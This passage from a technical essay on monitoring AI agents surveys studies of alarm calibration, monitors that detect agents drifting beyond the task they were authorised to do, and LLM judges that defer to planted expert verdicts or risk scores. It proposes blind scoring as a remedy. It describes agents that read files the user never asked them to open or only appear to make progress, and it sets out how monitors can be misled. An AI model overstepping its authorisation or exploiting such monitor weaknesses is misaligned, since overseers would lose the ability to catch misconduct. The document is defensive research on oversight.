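E-valuator was tested on detecting wrong answers, which are common and easy to label. Claude Sonnet 4 got 43% of the MATH problems wrong, so 1,000 calibration runs contained about 430 failures. But if an agent breaks a rule in 1 run out of 10,000, an operator would have to label about a million runs to find 100 violations.

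Schirmer and colleagues also tested E-valuator on something somewhat closer to misconduct, conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a language model. E-valuator stayed within its limits on false alarms. But on one of the two datasets, where the verifier was a general safety filter, all the methods missed more than a fifth of the harmful conversations. The language models in this test only answered questions and did not use tools.

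The limit on false alarms also assumes that future runs resemble the calibration runs. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) also sets alarm thresholds from the peaks of safe cases, and it requires new safe cases to come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A new model, tool or type of task can break this assumption, as happened when Dubey moved a monitor from one model to another. Even without such a change, one early decision can lead an agent into situations that the calibration runs didn't cover.

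Useful evidence may also arrive late. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared agents' confidence at the final step of long tasks with their average confidence over the first 70% of the run. Final-step confidence was 15 percentage points higher than that average in correct runs and 6 points lower in incorrect ones. Midway through, correct and incorrect runs were much harder to tell apart. If a monitor has only such signals, its evidence will stay close to 1 for most of the run, and the trust score will keep most of its weight until near the end.

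### Whether the run is still the authorised task

An agent can also overstep without giving a wrong answer or reaching a state that a designer has defined as unsafe. It might complete a task correctly but read files that the user never asked it to open. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, August 2026) presented a monitor that checks whether the agent is still doing the task that the user authorised. At each step, a language model describes what the agent did. Fixed rules then score how far the agent has departed from its permitted role, its goal and the evidence it may rely on. The monitor keeps a running total, so small departures can add up and trigger an alarm.

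He and colleagues tested the monitor on 248 runs of desktop, finance and medical-records tasks. With the two larger of three language models, it left at least 95.8% of the harmless runs unflagged. It also detected most runs that drifted from the task, with an F1 score above 93% on all three kinds of task. In a separate test, the best measure based on single steps ranked a drifting run above a harmless one only 73% of the time.

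The monitor did much worse on runs that only appeared to make progress or that continued after the task was finished, with a median F1 score of 18%. The best result was 98%, on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows whether the work is complete. In finance and medical tasks, where agents mostly read documents and records, unnecessary checking looks much like careful work.

An operator can't multiply the monitor's total directly by an agent's prior odds, because the total is not a probability. E-valuator accepts scores on any scale, so it could convert the total into a likelihood ratio if there were enough labelled runs in which agents exceeded their authorisation.

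## Judges shown a prior verdict or a risk score

E-valuator keeps the agent's record separate from the evidence, so an operator can combine the two with a formula. A simpler design puts the record in the prompt of the language model that reads the run and leaves the weighting to that model. Two studies from November 2026 tested language models as judges of other systems' work in roughly this position. One gave the judges an expert's verdict and the other gave them a risk score. In both, the judges often followed the verdict or score despite clear evidence against it.

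### An expert's verdict in the judge's instructions

In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave each judge the full record of an agent's run and tools for inspecting the result, such as access to the database the agent had changed. The judges were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the open models Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. The five datasets covered databases, file management, web research, terminal tasks and software repairs, and each came with an independent check of whether the agent had succeeded.

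Brown and colleagues had a judge assess each run three times and took the majority verdict. They then added a note to the judge's instructions and had it assess the run three more times. According to the note, a domain expert had already reviewed the run and was confident in the opposite verdict.

| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Correct verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
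| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8% |

Opus 4.7 went from the most accurate judge to the least accurate when shown the note. The note almost never overturned Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts on software repairs, which made up about half of the runs. With each dataset weighted equally, it overturned 40% of Opus 4.7's correct verdicts and 17% of Sonnet 4.6's. Sonnet 4.6 had produced the runs in two of the datasets, including the software repairs, and Brown and colleagues suspect that it favoured its own work.

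Judges reversed 11% of correct verdicts on average when shown a note from someone who had "only skimmed" the run and thought the agent might not have finished, compared with 31% when the note came from the confident expert.

False claims of failure usually overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. The figures were 61% against 34% in the database tasks and 28% against 5% in the terminal tasks. The software repairs were the only exception, with 21% against 36%. A monitor that sees an agent's reputation could therefore make both kinds of error, but it may be more likely to reject a good run by an agent with a bad reputation than to accept a bad run by a trusted one.

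### How the judges arrived at the wrong verdict

Brown and colleagues had three language models compare each judge's work with and without the note, then assign every harmful change to one of three causes.

- **Over-trust:** The judge investigates properly, reaches the right conclusion and then adopts the expert's verdict anyway. In one run, an agent had to add 200 customer records to a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there and passed the run with 99% confidence. With the note, it confirmed the same thing, wrote that it would defer to the expert, and failed the run.
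- **Hallucination:** The judge invents a fact or a requirement. One judge confirmed that an agent had sorted nine files correctly, then failed the run because the agent had supposedly worked in the wrong directory.
- **Under-investigation:** The judge stops at the first sign that the expert is right. An agent that should have analysed a database of about 300,000 employees made up a table of 12 instead. Without a note, the judge looked at the real tables and rated the work 25% complete. With a note that the work was finished, it never queried those tables and gave 95%.

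For the two Claude judges, over-trust caused 67% to 75% of the harmful changes. The open models' errors were spread more evenly over the three causes. Three people also labelled 97 of the changes without seeing the models' answers, and they attributed 73% to over-trust, 18% to under-investigation and 9% to hallucination. The models chose hallucination too often, in 26 cases instead of 9, but they also identified over-trust as the main cause.

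More investigation is unlikely to help the Claude judges much, because they usually had the right evidence already. They gave in more often in runs where they took more steps. This does not prove that investigating made them worse, since difficult runs could cause both more steps and more doubt.

### A weight that depends on the wording

How much an expert's verdict should count depends on how often the expert is right. The judges had no information about that, so they could only go by the wording of the note. Brown and colleagues measured the note's influence by asking Sonnet 4.6 which of seven or nine types of error a failed run contained. The notes claimed that the run contained all of them. Sonnet 4.6 had originally left some types unmarked, and the table shows what share of those it added because of the note.

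| What varied | Version | Share added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source of the claim | Domain expert | 80% |
| | No source given | 62% |
| | Automated checker | 54% |
| | Earlier language-model judge | 38% |
| Certainty of the claim | "Definitely" | 62% |
| | "Likely" | 41% |
| | "Possibly" | 22% |

Giving less weight to less certain claims is sensible, but these weights are not based on anyone's error rate. A claim with no source counted for more than a claim from an automated checker, even though an operator can measure a checker's reliability.

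Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included a supposed score from an earlier review, which was a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average when shown this score. In a closer analysis of one writing task, GPT-4.1's average grade fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On another task, the size of the score did matter. An operator who puts a trust score of 0.92 into a prompt therefore can't assume that the model will treat it differently from 0.60, or know how large any difference will be.

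*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested reputation more directly. Eight models looked for security flaws in the same code, but the researchers changed the description of its author or the result of an earlier scan. The table shows the change in percentage points when the author was described as a first-time contributor with a rejected contribution instead of a long-time contributor, and when the earlier scan had marked the code as vulnerable instead of safe.

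| Model | Unproven author: flaws detected | Unproven author: false alarms | Bad scan result: flaws detected | Bad scan result: false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 | +46 | +45 | +41 | +45 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +17 | +20 | +25 | +20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0 | +28 | +32 |
| GPT-5.2 | +1 | −3 | −9 | −11 |

Detections and false alarms changed by similar amounts, so the models became more or less willing to flag code but no better at telling good code from bad. A prior should have this effect, since it changes how much evidence a flag requires without adding evidence about the code. But the size of the change is unrelated to how often such authors write vulnerable code, and with GPT-5.2, a bad scan result even made a flag less likely.

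A flag is weaker evidence of a bad run when the judge has seen the agent's poor record. Suppose a judge that hasn't seen the record flags 75% of bad runs and 25% of good ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. After seeing it, the judge flags 90% of bad runs and 60% of good ones, so the ratio falls to 1.5. If the prior probability of a bad run is 10%, a flag should then raise it to 14%, but an operator who still uses the old ratio would get 25%.

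### When a note is worth showing

The notes in Brown and colleagues' study were much worse than a competent reviewer's. They always contradicted the judge's first verdict, so they were right only when the judge had been wrong, about a quarter of the time. But the study's data allow a rough estimate of how accurate a note must be for a judge to benefit from seeing it.

Let e be the share of notes that are right, and assume that the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the judge's and that a note which agrees with the judge changes nothing. Opus 4.7 would then lose 287 × (1 − e) correct verdicts and gain 150 × e. These are equal when

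e = 287 / (287 + 150) = 66%

The same calculation gives 62% for GPT-OSS-120B, 57% for Qwen3-235B and 49% for Sonnet 4.6. The next table compares Opus 4.7 with the rule of always using either the judge's own first verdict or the note, whichever is right more often, regardless of the details of the run.

| Share of notes that are right | Opus 4.7 sees the note | Always follow the more reliable source |
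| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 69% | 76% |
| 75% | 80% | 76% |
| 90% | 87% | 90% |

Opus 4.7 does better than the rule when the notes are of middling quality, but worse when they are very bad or very good, because it cannot distinguish bad notes from good ones. It is more likely to abandon a wrong verdict than a correct one, so it must have some information about when its first verdict is likely to be wrong. A formula that receives only a yes or no from the judge loses this information, which is a good reason to ask for a graded score.

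Brown and colleagues also tried four ways of making Sonnet 4.6 less deferential. The best was one line warning the judge that earlier verdicts might be unreliable and telling it to reach its own conclusion from the evidence. It cut the share of correct verdicts overturned from 18% to 5%, but also cut the share of wrong verdicts corrected from 30% to 12%. If the judge is right three-quarters of the time without a note, the warning raises accuracy only when fewer than about 68% of the notes are right, because with better notes it prevents more corrections than errors.

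Brown and colleagues wrote the warning with this kind of note in mind, so it may also work less well elsewhere. Kapetanovic and colleagues tried a similar warning on GPT-4.1. When the model sorted marketing messages into categories, a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points, and the warning eliminated this drop. But when the model graded a summary, the warning did not reduce the effect of the earlier score.

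The lost corrections matter because some of them came from more thorough checking. In one web research task, an agent wrongly claimed that a film was on a director's published list of favourites. The page was blocked, and without a note the judge assumed the claim was true. When it was given a note that the run had failed, the judge found an archived copy of the page and saw that the film was not on it. According to Brown and colleagues, about a third of the corrections rested on such new checks. In another 29%, the judge deferred to the note and the note happened to be right. In the rest, the judge reinterpreted evidence it already had.

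### A risk score in a Bitcoin monitoring pipeline

A trust score usually reaches a judge as one of several inputs in a larger system. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, examined a system of this kind, which looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. Its parts work in this order:

1. One detector gives each transaction a risk score, and another scores the wallets linked to it.
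2. An investigator, a language model with tools, gathers evidence about the transaction and its surroundings.
3. A compliance agent looks up relevant regulations.
4. A judge, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, reads the evidence, the regulations and the risk score, and decides whether to flag the transaction.
5. A gate cancels the judge's flag if the cited regulations do not support it.
6. A fixed rule flags the transaction anyway if a linked wallet scores at least 0.90.

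Chaughule and colleagues tested four models as the judge on 76 sets of evidence, changing only the risk score in the prompt, to either 0.10 or 0.90. Some sets described money laundering, or a matching harmless case, in plain words. Others were real Bitcoin transactions, whose features are numbers with no stated meaning. The table shows how many percentage points the higher score added to the share of cases flagged. The pipeline's own prompt told the judge to match its verdict to the risk level, while a neutral prompt described the score as an uncertain estimate.

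| Judge | Plain descriptions, pipeline's prompt | Plain descriptions, neutral prompt | Bitcoin data, pipeline's prompt | Bitcoin data, neutral prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The zero for Qwen2.5 14B is not a sign of good judgement, because with that prompt it never flagged a Bitcoin transaction at all.

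The most informative cases paired a clear description with a risk score that contradicted it, such as an obvious violation scored 0.10. The deployed judge followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5 14B and 16% for Llama 3.1 70B.

These figures can't be applied to current monitors. All four judges are open models from 2024, and the deployed one is small even among those. The pipeline's prompt also came close to instructing the judge to defer. With the neutral prompt, the effect on plain descriptions fell by half for Llama 3.1 8B and by more for the others. The newer Claude models in the study by Brown and colleagues also deferred, but to an expert's explicit verdict.

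The judge's deference changed few final decisions, because other parts of the pipeline had more influence. Chaughule and colleagues switched the judge, the gate and the fixed rule on and off in every combination, then calculated each one's average effect on the chance of a flag, known as its Shapley value. Over 120 cases, the pipeline flagged 58.7% of the time. The fixed rule accounted for 55.4 of those percentage points, or about 94%. The judge added 11.9 points, all of them false alarms on legal transactions, and the gate removed 8.7 by cancelling most of those false alarms.

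The fixed rule decided most cases, but it barely distinguished illicit transactions from legal ones. In a separate sample, the pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 legal ones, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, and every flag came from the rule. A person reading the output would not notice this, because the judge writes a justification that cites regulations. The citations are also weak evidence that the judge relied on those regulations. When Chaughule and colleagues hid the score and replaced the regulations with ones that did not apply, the deployed judge still flagged 90% of the violations described in plain words.

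If such a pipeline monitored AI agents, the judge's agreement with a poor trust score would look like a second opinion, although the judge might only have copied the score.

### Why hiding the score was not enough

The obvious remedy is to remove the score from the judge's prompt. When Chaughule and colleagues did this, Llama 3.1 8B flagged all 120 cases. Qwen2.5 14B was more selective, but it flagged 72% of the legal transactions with high risk scores and only 37% of those with low scores, even though it could not see the scores.

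The likely explanation is that the investigator saw the score before gathering the evidence. Chaughule and colleagues trained a simple classifier to guess, from the form of the evidence, whether a legal transaction had a high or low score. The strongest clues were the number of wallet look-ups, the number of tool errors and whether the investigator had run out of steps. The classifier ranked a high-score case above a low-score one 80% of the time, compared with 49% when the labels were shuffled.

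Part of this link may come from the transactions themselves. A transaction with many linked wallets could require more look-ups and also get a higher risk score, whatever the investigator knew. But other research suggests that early hints affect what a model looks for. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies confirmation bias in how language models select evidence, rather than in how they interpret it, and *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a hypothesis from the user can guide an agent's search.

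The same thing could easily happen with AI agents. Suppose an investigator sees an agent's low trust score and therefore opens twice as many files and reports twice as many oddities. A judge that never sees the score will still read a longer and more worrying report. If a formula then multiplies the judge's result by the agent's prior odds, the low score counts twice, once through the prior odds and once through the report.

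### Scoring the evidence blind

To avoid this, both the investigator and the judge have to work without seeing the agent's track record. The operator can then convert the judge's score into a likelihood ratio, as E-valuator does, and combine it with the agent's prior odds using a fixed formula.

Forensic scientists have a similar procedure called linear sequential unmasking. As *Biased and Biasing* explains, examiners start with the evidence and learn about the suspect or the theory of the case only later. But the right order may not be enough if the same person can still revise the first conclusion. In *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making*, participants determined the manner of death in cases with a single gunshot wound. They changed their autopsy-based conclusions to fit the background information, regardless of which they saw first. Some of these changes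 may have been reasonable, because the autopsy was of limited help in these cases. Still, a monitor should save the blind score and use the formula to combine it with the track record, instead of asking the judge to reconsider.

Human reviewers need the same protection. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants thought a face looked more like a suspect's when a computer had supposedly given it a high similarity score, although the scores were random.

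The blind judge should still see the whole run. In *Evidence Lock Before Commitment*, Singh (2026) had one model call write down the evidence for and against two answers, and a second call choose between them from those notes alone. The choices agreed with human preferences 4 to 6 percentage points less often than when a single call listed the evidence and chose with the answers still in its context. A summary leaves things out, and the second call could not check the notes against the original answers.

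Blind judging also can't make up for a judge's lack of competence. Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested judges that solve a programming task themselves before comparing a candidate program with their own solution. On one task, an ordinary judge gave high scores to 90 of 96 faulty programs in one trial and 93 in another, and this method reduced the number to zero. On another task, where the judge's own solution was wrong, the method raised the number from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75.

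Chaughule and colleagues caution that deferring to a good detector is not irrational when the judge cannot read the evidence. Their detector ranked an illicit Bitcoin transaction above a legal one 87% of the time, while the judge saw only anonymous numbers. With the detector's score removed from its prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 89% of illicit transactions and 87% of legal ones, a likelihood ratio of 1.02. Multiplying the prior odds by 1.02 barely changes them, so the detector's score determines the verdict without any special rule for this case. A judge that can read the evidence has a higher ratio, and its opinion counts for more.

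The blind version that Chaughule and colleagues tested sent a case to a person whenever the judge and the fixed rule disagreed or the gate rejected a flag, rather than using such a formula. With Qwen2.5 14B as the judge, the share of illicit transactions sent to a person rose from 45% to 100% (all eight in the sample), but the share of legal ones also rose, from 57% to 73%. A formula would avoid much of this reviewing, because a flag from a judge with a ratio close to 1 would rarely justify a review.

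A harder objection to blind scoring is that it also discards the useful part of a note. Brown and colleagues argue that a judge should be shown an earlier verdict but accept it only if its own investigation confirms it. None of the remedies they tested achieved this. Even correct information can distract a judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that when judges scored news summaries, a correct reference summary cancelled most of the benefit of seeing the source. Reference answers did help with questions that had a single right answer.

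An operator can keep the benefit by telling the judge what to check but not what the reviewer concluded. When Brown and colleagues' note only asked Sonnet 4.6 to verify the listed error types, the model added 22% to 24% of the remaining ones, compared with 46% to 65% when the note claimed they were present. In the employee database example, the operator could ask the judge to compare the agent's table with the original ones, without mentioning that anyone thinks the work is complete. Trusted and distrusted agents should get the same checks, because otherwise the choice of checks would again reveal the agent's record.

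An operator can test an existing monitor for both problems. The operator can rerun the judge on the same evidence with a different trust score to see whether its verdict follows the score, and can train a simple classifier to predict the score from the investigator's reports to see whether the evidence already contains it. The classifier test should use only runs that ended well, because distrusted agents may behave worse, and the classifier could then predict their scores from actual misconduct.
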